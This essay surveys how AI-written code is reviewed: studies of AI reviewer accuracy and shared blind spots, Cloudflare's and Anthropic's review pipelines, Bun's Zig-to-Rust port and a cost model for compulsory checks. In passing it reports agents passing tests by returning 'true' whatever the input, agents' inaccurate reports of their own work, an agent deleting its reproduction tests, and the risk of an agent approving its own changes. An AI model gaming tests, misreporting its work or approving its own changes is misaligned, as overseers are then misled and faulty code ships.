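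Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Successive AI tools raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180%, but releases by only 30%. Part of the difference may come from review, but it could also come from testing, planning or code that was never worth releasing.

Review is becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests without detectable AI use, so the decline isn't confined to code that agents wrote. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI received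 no explicit review before open-source projects closed them. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This allocates attention poorly, because those contributors are less likely to know what else a change might affect.

Vendors publish more dramatic numbers, but these are weak evidence. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* quotes figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The second figure is hard to interpret without the starting level, since it fits both a rise from 1% to 1.3% and one from 50% to 66%. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ in other ways, and Faros AI gains customers if managers worry about what they can't see. Jellyfish, which sells a similar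 product, said of an early version of Chen and Stratton's study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

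## Review by other AI agents

Other agents now review much of the code that people no longer read, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. The simplest kind of AI review is to ask a model to find bugs in a diff. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this and got vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). They then built a more elaborate system.

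### How an agent review works

An agent review usually starts in a new session, which contains the diff and the repository but not the author's reasoning. If an agent has wrongly concluded that every fourth year is a leap year, a reviewer that continues the same conversation may well accept that rule too. Bun's paired reviewers worked in separate sessions. The new session can use the same model as the author. techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline* gives an example in which a model wrote code that let any user write to any chat by changing an identifier in the request, and a reviewer using the same model caught the flaw.

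A fresh session still includes the author's comments and description of the change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe a change to Selenium, a website-testing tool, that contained a faulty condition every model endorsed. A comment and the description both stated the intended behaviour, and the models missed that the code didn't implement it. It is probably safer to give the reviewer the original bug report and tell it to treat the author's description as a claim to check.

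Cloudflare divides each review among up to seven specialist agents, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the file that tells coding agents how a project works. Each specialist has a list of things to report. The security reviewer also has a list of things to ignore, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare found that telling a model what not to report matters most, because developers soon ignore frequent speculative warnings.

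A coordinator then merges duplicate findings, drops weak ones and reads the source code if it isn't sure. It also follows written rules to decide whether to approve the change. A single warning doesn't prevent approval. If several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, the coordinator withdraws any approval it gave earlier. One critical finding blocks the merge, but a human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass".

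Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a stricter arrangement at another software company. The AI only produces findings, and a small, tested program turns them into a decision. The same findings always lead to the same decision, although a wrong finding can still lead to a wrong decision.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviewers reported about 1.2 findings per review, and people used the override 288 times, on 0.6% of changes. The low override rate, of which Cloudflare is proud, is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that leans towards approval gives people few blocks to override. The post doesn't report how many findings were right or how many faults the reviewers missed.

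Cloudflare also matches the number of reviewers to the size of the change. A change of ten lines or fewer gets only the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless it touches security-related files. Under that rule, changing February from 28 days to 29 would get the lightest review, although it alters every February invoice. Rewind argues that risk has almost nothing to do with line count, and gives the example of a twelve-line database change that could take a service offline.

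### The reviewer's advantage

The argument for adversarial review is that a reviewer needs to find only one flaw to stop a faulty change, while the author has to get everything right. If a change contains three faults and a reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing each, it will notice at least one and send the change back 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

But it will notice all three only 12.5% of the time. The reviewer's advantage therefore applies only to rejecting changes, because a safe approval requires finding every serious fault. If the author repairs only what the reviewer reported, the other faults remain in the next round.

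### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get past both and the second review adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

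*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share that each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

This calculation assumes that the author acts on a finding from either reviewer. To reduce false alarms, a team might instead require both reviewers to report a fault independently. If their misses are independent, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of faults then get through, compared with 20% for one reviewer. Fewer get through if a second agent is asked to check a finding, because confirming a fault is usually easier than discovering it.

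The main objection to agent review is that reviewers built on the same model are likely to miss many of the same problems. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's review process, in which every reviewer is Claude. When paddo had models redo old changes to a real project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time.

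paddo also collected 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, though about a quarter of its findings overall were wrong. These numbers are rough. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some commits landed between the two reviews. There is also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

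Yang, He and colleagues compared merging several reviews by one model with merging reviews by different models. They collected 1,000 known bugs from open-source projects and gave agents the pull requests that had introduced them. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the known bug among its top five findings in 57.3% of cases. Merging three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the figure to 60.8%, and merging reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%. Using different models brought no extra benefit here, although two of the three came from OpenAI and a one-point difference could easily be chance.

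Both gains were small. If the three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol had been independent, only about 8% of the bugs (0.427³) would have been missed by all three. The merged review missed 39%. Part of that gap may come from the merging step, which can discard a correct finding or rank it below the top five.

Models from different companies also miss many of the same faults. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced or failed to remove a security flaw. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, there would probably have been no flaws that all eight missed, since multiplying their individual miss rates gives an expected total of 0.05. Shared training data may explain part of the overlap, but some flaws are hard for any reviewer to find.

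A person may add more than another model does. The table compares two pairs of reviewers, using counts from these two studies.

| Reviewers | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both | Missed by both, if misses overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, on security flaws | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| People and Claude Opus 5, on known bugs | 14% | 18% | 28% |

The two GPT models overlapped almost as much as they could have, while the overlap between people and Claude was closer to what independent reviewers would produce. However, the human success rate of 50% in the second row reflects how the researchers built the set: half of the bugs were caught by human reviewers before the merge, and half were found by people afterwards. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

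### Faults found and false alarms

The share of known faults that AI reviewers find varies widely between studies. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents including Claude Code and Codex found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems tested found about a third of 584 known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%.

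In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 included 71.9% of the bugs in its top five findings, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, included 47.7%. On the security flaws that Yang, Yang and colleagues collected, results ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% and its predecessor 55.8%. Results evidently depend on the choice of model, and published figures soon go out of date as new models are released.

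Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that people found later. Agents did worse on large diffs and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. Their odds of finding a bug were about half as high when the pull request was itself a bug fix, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and paid less attention to what else it might break. On proprietary code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff.

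Agents usually find the right file but often misunderstand the fault. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in only about 8% of their turns. In the security study, agents commented on the right file in 68% of their misses but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight models commented on the file, but four reported that the program was failing to free the memory. An author who believed those reports might add code to free it and leave the real fault in place.

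Requiring the reviewer to reproduce a fault would help the author check whether it is real. For example, a reviewer that claims a function mishandles leap days could support the claim with a test that fails on the new code. Some valid findings, such as a confusing name, can't be shown with a failing test, so a project that blocks changes only on failing tests will have to treat other comments as advice.

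False alarms are harder to measure than misses, because a finding that doesn't match the known fault may be a real but unrecorded one. According to *CR-Bench* (2026), agents that report only what they are sure of miss serious faults, while agents that report more produce noise that puts engineers off using them. In the study by Yang, Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's security tool, Codex Security, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but produced more findings and cost about ten times as much.

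Vendors report few false alarms. When Anthropic launched its commercial review service, it said engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. The true rate could be higher, since busy people may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives a price of about $15–25 per review, which is more than Cloudflare's system costs.

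There is less evidence about how people respond to AI reviews. Yang, He and colleagues summarise a controlled study in which experienced developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. In another study, of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer to close. Both studies concern comments, so they don't settle whether people read a change less carefully once an AI has approved it. That is the greater worry if a project relies on both AI and human review.

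### Review on the Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains how the team checks it. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

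A classifier then sets how many people must approve the change. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, documentation and other low-risk changes need no human approval, ordinary product changes need one person, and the riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the first hasn't. Willison also reports that the team still reviews critical changes by hand and relies more on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product.

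From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The figures also don't show how much of the effect came from agent review and how much from the team's other checks.

One pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. The team checked the code history and found that about 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review. The reviewer had mostly been finding old faults a few at a time, as one would expect if it notices only some of them on each pass. One clean review is therefore weak evidence that no faults remain.

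Such loops are more likely when an agent wrote the change, because agents act on even trivial comments and each repair prompts another review. The loops can also run unattended. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on the team commonly fixes what a reviewer found before the human author returns.

According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds of review and asks the author to rethink the change. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Fewer rounds save time, but a reviewer that missed more faults could also need fewer rounds. To guard against that, the team tests its reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting.

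InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that the team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker that would automatically require more human approval when reverts or incidents rise. Engineers watch these figures and can respond themselves, but they want the automatic version before they let more changes merge without human approval.

An agent that can approve changes might approve its own. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* advises projects to name only people as code owners, cancel approvals when new commits arrive and never give agents the owners' credentials.

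### What agent review can replace

Yang, He and colleagues think that agents can review changes without human supervision only if the changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm. For other changes, agents can do much of the first reading. They are good at finding faults visible in the diff, and in this study they were better than people at catching severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

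Tests remain necessary because review agents seldom run the code. Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly miss effects on other systems and faults that depend on timing. An agent may suspect such a problem from reading the code, but confirming it usually takes a test that runs the other system or forces the timing. If a calculation has to be right for every possible input, even many clean reviews cannot replace a proof.

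A person still has to judge whether the change is wanted and take responsibility for it. If an agent changes February to 29 days in a table of month lengths, a reviewing agent can search the repository and find that billing uses the same table, and a test can show which invoices would change. Somebody at the company then has to decide whether customers should pay for the extra day.

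## Code removed and code added

A reviewer who can't read a whole change can safely skim some deletions to leave more time for the new lines, but skimming others is dangerous. The number of deleted lines is a poor guide to which deletions are safe to skim.

A diff shows an edited line as one line removed and one added, even if the edit only changes 28 to 29. Many removed lines are therefore just the old version of an edited line, and a reviewer reads them together with the new version. Lines removed without a replacement are harder to judge.

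### The case for lighter checks

Deleted code can't contain a new mistake, and nobody has to understand or maintain it. Git keeps the old lines in the project's history, so restoring a deleted file is normally easy. In a language such as Rust, the compiler also catches many bad deletions, because a program that still calls a missing function won't build.

*Small CLs*, part of Google's published guidance, says that authors can usually "count deletion of an entire file as being just one line of change". A CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a proposed change.

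The allowance covers only whole files, so deleting one check from the middle of a file doesn't qualify. The guide's reason is that a whole-file deletion doesn't take the reviewer very long, which concerns reading time rather than risk. The allowance is listed among cases where a large change is more acceptable, so it affects how big a change may be but doesn't exempt deletions from review. Under the guide, the system should still work well for users and developers after each change lands.

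The same list makes an exception for changes generated by an automatic refactoring tool that the author trusts completely. A coding agent doesn't qualify, because it can make a different choice in every file.

### What a deletion can take away

These invented deletions from a calendar program show how little the line count reveals.

| What the change removes | Lines | Effect on users | Would a test fail? |
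|---|---|---|---|
| An old parser file that nothing loads | 3,000 | None | No |
| A check that the month is between 1 and 12 | 1 | An impossible month makes the program read past the end of its table | Only if a test uses an impossible month |
| A workaround for a phone that sends dates in the wrong order | 4 | Imports from that phone go wrong | Only if someone kept the original complaint as a test |
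| Support for dates written as week numbers | 200 | A few people lose a feature they rely on | Only if the change leaves the feature's tests in place |
| The test for 29 February 2100 | 5 | None today | No |

The check on the month may look redundant because every function that calls this code already rejects bad months. If an agent deletes it for that reason, the code still works until someone adds a caller that lets a bad month through. The program will then stop with an error if the language checks positions in a table, but otherwise it may return whatever is next in memory. When real projects overfilled Bun's list of file names, such a bounds check stopped the Rust version from overwriting other memory.

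Passing tests are especially weak evidence that a deletion is safe. If a pull request deletes a line and the suite still passes, either the line did nothing useful or the tests don't check what it did, as with an uncaught mutant in mutation testing.

Requiring a reproduction test doesn't help much either, because removing a safeguard adds no behaviour to test. The only test that could fail is one somebody wrote when adding the safeguard, and the same pull request may delete that test.

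### Bun's two pull requests

The pull request that moved Bun to Rust added 1,009,257 lines and removed 4,024. michaellady took the first figure from GitHub's records, and Techzine's *Bun takes a surprising step from Zig to Rust* reported that only a few thousand lines had been removed. That is strangely few for a rewrite, and the reason is that the Zig code stayed in the repository beside the Rust code that replaced it.

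A second pull request, number 30680, appeared minutes after the merge and would have deleted most of the remaining Zig. An AI-written article in The Machine Herald (2026) lists 639,678 lines removed and 22 added, across 1,236 files. Even if the pull request had deleted every file completely and each deletion counted as one line, the total would be about 1,236, more than the 1,000 lines that Google's guide considers usually too large. The guide also warns against spreading a change over many files.

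The second pull request was soon labeled "AI slop", and accounts differ about where the label came from. Anderson reported that GitHub flagged the pull request automatically. The Machine Herald repeats this, but adds that the human author had already titled the pull request "ai slop" and that Sumner closed it without merging. quasigloam, in *GitHub PR #30680 for Bun project flagged as premature AI-generated submission*, quotes the text that replaced the original description. The new text says that the pull request "has been marked as AI slop", without naming who marked it, and explains that AI-written pull requests are sometimes submitted too early.

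That explanation seems to be a stock message. In *Zig Creator Calls Spade a Spade, Anthropic Blows Smoke*, a discussion on a forum for Zig programmers, someone links to another Bun pull request with the same title, from the project's own bot. Most likely, Bun's repository automatically rewrites a pull request's title and description when somebody applies a label. If so, GitHub only did what the project had configured it to do, and who applied the label is still unclear.

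Neither the label nor CodeRabbit's automated review is evidence of whether the deletion was safe. CodeRabbit selected 300 of the files and produced no actionable comments, but a reviewer looking for faults in new code will find little in a change that adds only 22 lines. The deletion's safety depended on whether the Rust version did everything the Zig files did, and nobody could learn that from a diff of the deletion alone.

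It is also unclear when the Zig code was removed. On 16 May, gu-log's *Bun Moving to Rust Should Not Have Become a Language War* (2026) said that a third pull request, number 30683, had removed the remaining 1,290 Zig files. That was probably premature. On 4 June, Bun's bot still described number 30683 as unfinished work on which another pull request depended (robobun, *Rename Zig-prefixed names in the JSC bindings to Bun equivalents*, 2026). The bot's search of the repository also found Zig files that were kept for reference and no longer compiled. The old code therefore stayed in the repository for at least three weeks after the merge.

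### Omissions that neither diff reveals

Suppose a Zig function contains two checks, and an agent translating it accidentally omits one. The two diffs would look like this.

| | Diff that adds the Rust code | Diff that deletes the Zig code |
|---|---|---|
| The check that the agent translated | One line added | One line removed |
| The check that the agent forgot | Nothing | One line removed |

The first diff removes no lines, because the Zig file is still there. The second diff removes every line of Zig, including the forgotten check, which looks no different from the lines that have a Rust equivalent. A reviewer who read both diffs in full would still miss the omission unless they matched the removed Zig against the added Rust.

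A reviewer who looks up each line of the Rust code in the Zig can find lines that are wrong or invented. To find missing code, they have to start from the Zig, list what each function checks, calls, returns and cleans up, and look for each item in the Rust. An agent that sees only the diff can't do this. In Sumner's account, the reviewer that caught the early-freed pipe had only the diff, so a setup like that needs a second reviewer who has the old code.

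Three weeks after the merge, Bun's team was still finding omissions. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) describes a pull request that dealt with 2,327 notes about unfinished or doubtful work in the Rust code. More than half of the notes were out of date, but about 495 led the agents to fix code or complete an outstanding check. The agents used the matching Zig files to work out what the code was meant to do. michaellady's search just after the merge, which found none of the agents' standard markers for postponed work, was probably too narrow.

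Several of the fixes restored behaviour that the port had lost. A function for opening a web address hadn't been launching anything, Bun had stopped falling back to its help text when it had no file to run, and some checks in debug builds had disappeared. It is unclear how many of these Sumner later included among the 19 known regressions. The agents could find these losses because of the notes, but there would have been no note to follow if an agent had dropped something without noticing.

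One of these repairs shows why it is risky to delete code just because it never runs. Bun has code that registers each server so that hot reloading can find it. In the Rust version, this code had never run because Bun set up the table of servers incorrectly. When agents repaired the table, starting a second server under hot reloading crashed the program, which CI caught before the merge. A day earlier, records of which code ran would have shown the registration code as unused, and an agent might reasonably have deleted it, even though it was unused only because of a mistake in the port.

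The same pull request removed about 18,000 lines of comments that referred to the Zig version, including pointers to particular files and lines and notes on where the two versions differed. Deleting comments doesn't change what a program does, and a tool can confirm that a diff touches nothing else by stripping the comments from the old and new code and comparing the rest. The deletion makes comparing the code with the Zig version harder later, but comments that point to deleted files would eventually mislead readers. The agents rewrote the comments that explain why `unsafe` code is safe instead of deleting them.

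An agent's own assurance that it left nothing out can't replace the comparison, since agents' reports of their work are often wrong.

### What agents tend to add and delete

Agents have good reasons to add code and leave the old code alone. If an agent writes a new date parser beside the old one, all the existing tests still pass, whereas deleting the old one may break something the agent hasn't read. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied added 30% more lines after adopting agents, without resolving significantly more issues. This could be because some of the new code duplicated or surrounded old code, or because agents just write longer solutions.

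A faithful translation also copies dead code. Buz, an independent continuation of Bun's pre-Rust code, reports removing more than 11,000 lines of dead code. Bun's agents translated every Zig file, so they probably spent some effort on unused code. The June pull request removed several unused parts from the Rust version.

Agents will delete a lot of code when the task requires it. According to Sumner, the June pull request removed 14,705 lines and added 13,985, apparently before the agents went through the comments. Agents also delete things people would have liked to keep. For example, Google's agent deleted its own reproduction tests before submitting its patches.

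It is hard to say how often these deletions break something. Revert rates don't measure this, because they count whole pull requests, and most pull requests both add and remove lines. A project could get a rough estimate from its own history by counting how many of the regressions it has traced to a cause came from a removed line.

### How to check a removal

Suppose an agent proposes to delete `parse_week`, a function that reads dates such as "2024-W09-4" (the fourth day of the ninth week, or 29 February 2024). The agent should first find out why the function exists. Git can show which commit introduced each line, and the commit's description may mention a customer or a bug report. If a line was added as part of a fix, the agent can remove it and rerun the original reproduction. This search is less useful in Bun than it used to be, because for most of the Rust code it ends at the single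 commit that contains the whole port. A reader then has to find the matching Zig file and continue in its history. The comments that the team removed would also have helped with this.

A search for the function's name is quick and should include settings, documentation and the company's other repositories. After robobun renamed parts of Bun, it searched for the old names and found only a group it had kept on purpose and those in the old Zig files. A search can't find a name that the program assembles while running. If the calendar joins "parse_" to whatever format a user selects, the text `parse_week` may appear only in the function itself.

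A reachability analysis is more thorough than a name search. It starts from every point where the program can begin, follows all the calls and reports whatever it never reaches. This also finds groups of functions that call one another but that nothing else calls, which a name search would report as in use. The analysis has to cover every version of the program that the team builds. If it covers only the Linux version, for example, it will report Windows code as unreachable. Like a name search, it can also miss calls to functions whose names the program assembles as it runs.

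Tests make unused code harder to find, because a function with a test always has at least one caller. Google's Sensenmann, a system that finds unused code and proposes deleting it, therefore treats a library and its tests as a unit. It combines dependency records with logs of which programs have been run, and sends its proposed deletions to engineers for review. Google reported in 2023 that Sensenmann was landing more than 1,000 deletions a week. Meta's equivalent, SCARF, also combines code analysis with usage records.

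If a file really is unreachable, deleting it should often leave the finished program unchanged. When a project's builds are repeatable, the team can build the program with and without the file and compare the results byte by byte. That would suit the change proposed by springmin, in *build*. Bun's build was still generating Zig files that nothing used, and removing them would have cut the number of generating steps from 95 to 78. Nobody needs to read the contents of such files to know that the program doesn't depend on them. (The pull request closed without landing.)

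The team can log each use of code that is reachable but may have no users, but the logging period has to be long enough to catch rare uses. If a customer's accounts program sends week dates once a year, on a day the team doesn't know, 90 days of logs have only about a 25% chance of including that day. A function needed only on 29 February may show no activity for almost four years.

Usage records are a poor way to judge safeguards. The check on the month may run a million times a day and never reject anything, because nobody has sent an impossible month yet. An agent that counted only rejections would conclude the check was useless. To justify deleting it, the agent should list every caller and the line in each that already rejects bad months. The reviewer should ask what will protect any caller added later.

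Before deleting a feature, the team can switch it off and leave the code in place. Anyone who sends a week date then gets an error explaining whom to contact, and the team can restore the feature by changing one setting. The team deletes the code once the yearly jobs have had time to run. Switching off a safeguard is a bad way to test whether it matters, because the first sign of trouble may be damaged data.

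The pull request should list every test that it deletes, skips or weakens, and give a reason for each. CI can find missing tests by comparing names, but a weakened test keeps its name. Running the old tests on the new code finds both missing and weakened tests. If the change removes only support for week dates, only tests of week dates should fail. A failure in a test of 31 December would mean that the function had another use.

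A list like this would also help settle disputes like the one over changed tests in Bun's port, where *slopcoding at 90k github stars* repeats a commenter's accusation of tampering. Readers could see every edited assertion in one place and judge the edits themselves.

Opinions differ on when to delete code that a change has replaced. CodeRabbit's review of robobun's pull request quotes a rule from Bun's coding guidelines: "Delete dead code in the same PR that makes it dead." This rule works well for small changes, because the reviewer can see the replacement and the old code together. After a large rewrite, it is better to keep the old code until someone has compared the two versions in full and saved a working build of the old one.

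## Whether the checks should be compulsory

A policy on compulsory checks must specify which checks can block a change, which changes they apply to and who may waive them. Projects have very different policies, partly because their maintainers want different things from contributors.

### Projects that want a human author

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest policies on AI use. Its *Code of Conduct* bans code and prose written by language models, as well as using them to find bugs, translate a message or correct its spelling. Zig therefore rejects AI-written changes however well their authors have tested them.

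According to a summary by De Deyne (2026), Zig's developers value contributors over their contributions. They review newcomers' changes mainly to help those people become trusted colleagues, and reviewing a model's output doesn't serve that purpose. De Deyne also relays a question for projects without a ban: if a model wrote most of a pull request, why shouldn't the maintainer give the task to a model directly?

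Zig's ban excludes some good work. Willison (2026) reports that Bun's team, which uses AI heavily, modified its own copy of Zig so that Bun compiled four times as fast. The ban would exclude any part of that work that a model wrote. It is also hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell whether a model fixed someone's spelling.

LLVM, the compiler project, lets contributors use any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that nuisance contributions made with AI had increased during 2025. The policy's main principle is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it.

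LLVM does not allow agents to act in its spaces without a person's approval, whether they write code or post review comments. It also bans all use of AI on issues reserved for newcomers, because those issues are meant to help people learn.

The Linux kernel has a similar rule. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit a change, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the policy to a meeting of maintainers in 2025, after which the developer Sasha Levin promised to write it down but not to enforce it. Maintainers can't see whether a contributor has read the code, so the signature is only a promise. They know from it whom to ask when something breaks, but they still need other checks to find faults.

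### Teams that make human review optional

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. People may review pull requests but don't have to, agents review most of the code, and few checks block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

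Reading everything would have been impractical because, at 400 lines an hour, it would have taken nearly all the working time of the three engineers who started the project.

The team does enforce checks that need no human attention. Linters, which inspect code without running it, enforce rules on names and file sizes. Structural tests stop one layer of the program from depending on layers it shouldn't use.

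Lopopolo says that having so few gates would be irresponsible in a project with low output. But high output alone doesn't justify having so few, because a team that makes more changes also makes more mistakes. Corrections were easy here partly because the product was a beta for OpenAI's own staff and some outside testers. Even so, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave much of that work to agents too.

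*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM that forbids people to write or review code. Its agents soon learned to pass narrow tests by returning "true" whatever the input. The team therefore uses scenarios that follow a user through a whole task, and often keeps them outside the codebase. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour. The team uses a model to judge the results and calculates the share of runs that would probably satisfy a user.

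This share can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and 970 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory. The 30 failures might be scattered across many scenarios, or the three scenarios in which a company cuts off a former employee's access might fail every time. The score is 97% either way. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reach customers, so it is hard to judge how well the scenarios replace review.

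Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. The objection matters more for security software than for an internal beta, because customers who had no say in dropping review may suffer if the software fails.

Other teams vary their checks according to risk. The Claude Code team, for example, requires no human approval for documentation and two approvals for its riskiest code. *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also recommends directing human input to where it matters most. To do this, a team must be able to estimate how useful a check is.

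### A simple cost model

Requiring a check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + *W*

where *p* is the chance that a change contains a fault, *d* is the share of faults that the check catches, *L* is the extra cost of finding a fault after the change has landed, *C* is the cost of the check and *W* is the cost of the delay.

The table applies this to human review of two changes. All the figures are invented.

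| | Throwaway script | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (*p*) | 20% | 5% |
| Share that review catches (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra cost of a late fault (*L*) | $20 | $20,000 |
| **Average saving from review** | **$2** | **$500** |
| Cost of the reviewer's time (*C*) | $15 | $60 |
| Cost of the delay (*W*) | $5 | $40 |
| **Total cost of review** | **$20** | **$100** |

The script might rename a folder of holiday photos, and if it goes wrong, its owner restores the folder from a backup and asks the agent to try again. A fault in the payment system might charge thousands of customers twice. Reviewing the script therefore loses $18 on average, while reviewing the payment change gains $400, even though the script is four times as likely to be faulty.

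An automatic test that caught the same share of faults for $1 and without delay would be worth running even on the script. Lopopolo's team made a similar choice when it kept its automatic checks and made human review optional.

A check should get credit only for faults that the other checks miss. If tests have already removed four-fifths of the faults from the payment changes, the chance of a fault falls to 1%, and review saves $100 per change, which is what it costs. False alarms add to the cost of a check. If review holds up one in ten sound changes, at $200 each time, it costs another $19 per change.

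Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose one payment change in 10,000 contains a fault that would cost the company $5 million. The average loss is then $500 per change, and a review that catches half of such faults saves $250 on average, which is more than the review costs. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the company, it should be willing to pay more than $250 for the review.

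Teams rarely know these numbers accurately, but a rough estimate may be enough. If the other payment figures stay the same, review saves money as long as a late fault costs more than $4,000.

### Gradual release and rollback

A team can also reduce the cost of late faults. Suppose the payment team releases each change to 1% of its customers first and can undo it within minutes. If this cuts the cost of a late fault from $20,000 to $500, review saves $12.50 per change and no longer justifies its $100 cost.

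A staged release works only if somebody notices the fault before the release widens. If each stage lasts an hour and complaints take four hours to reach the team, everyone may have the faulty version before the first complaint arrives. An invoice error might go unnoticed until the end of the month.

Rolling back a change also has to undo the harm, which is impossible if a fault has exposed card numbers. If exposing every customer's card would cost $2 million, exposing 1% of them might still cost $20,000, and review would be worth $500 again. A team could therefore rely on rollback for the layout of a receipt but require review for code that stores card numbers, moves money or deletes records.

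Two older outages show how far a fault can spread. *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024) describes how an update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. A crashed computer may be unable to download the fix. The Week's *Blackouts* reports that in late 2025 a file at Cloudflare unexpectedly doubled in size, spread across the company's network and brought its system down. Data files and settings therefore need the same caution as code.

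Even a slow release can miss a dormant fault. In November 2026 an outage interrupted Microsoft's email and office software around the world. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that a server upgrade had failed, partly because of a latent defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to deploy in the summer. Tests and review might have missed that defect too, but it shows that a change can run for months without trouble and still be unsafe.

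### Rules that go stale or become rituals

Some people object to compulsory checks because agents keep improving. In the payment example, review is worth requiring only while more than 1% of changes are faulty. If agents improved until the rate was 0.5%, review would cost $100 per change and save $50.

A team can allow for this by writing down the fault rate at which the rule should end and a date to measure the rate again. After ending the rule, it can keep reviewing a random 5% of changes so that it doesn't have to rely on customers to discover a rise in faults. The rate may fall more slowly than agents improve, because people give better agents harder work.

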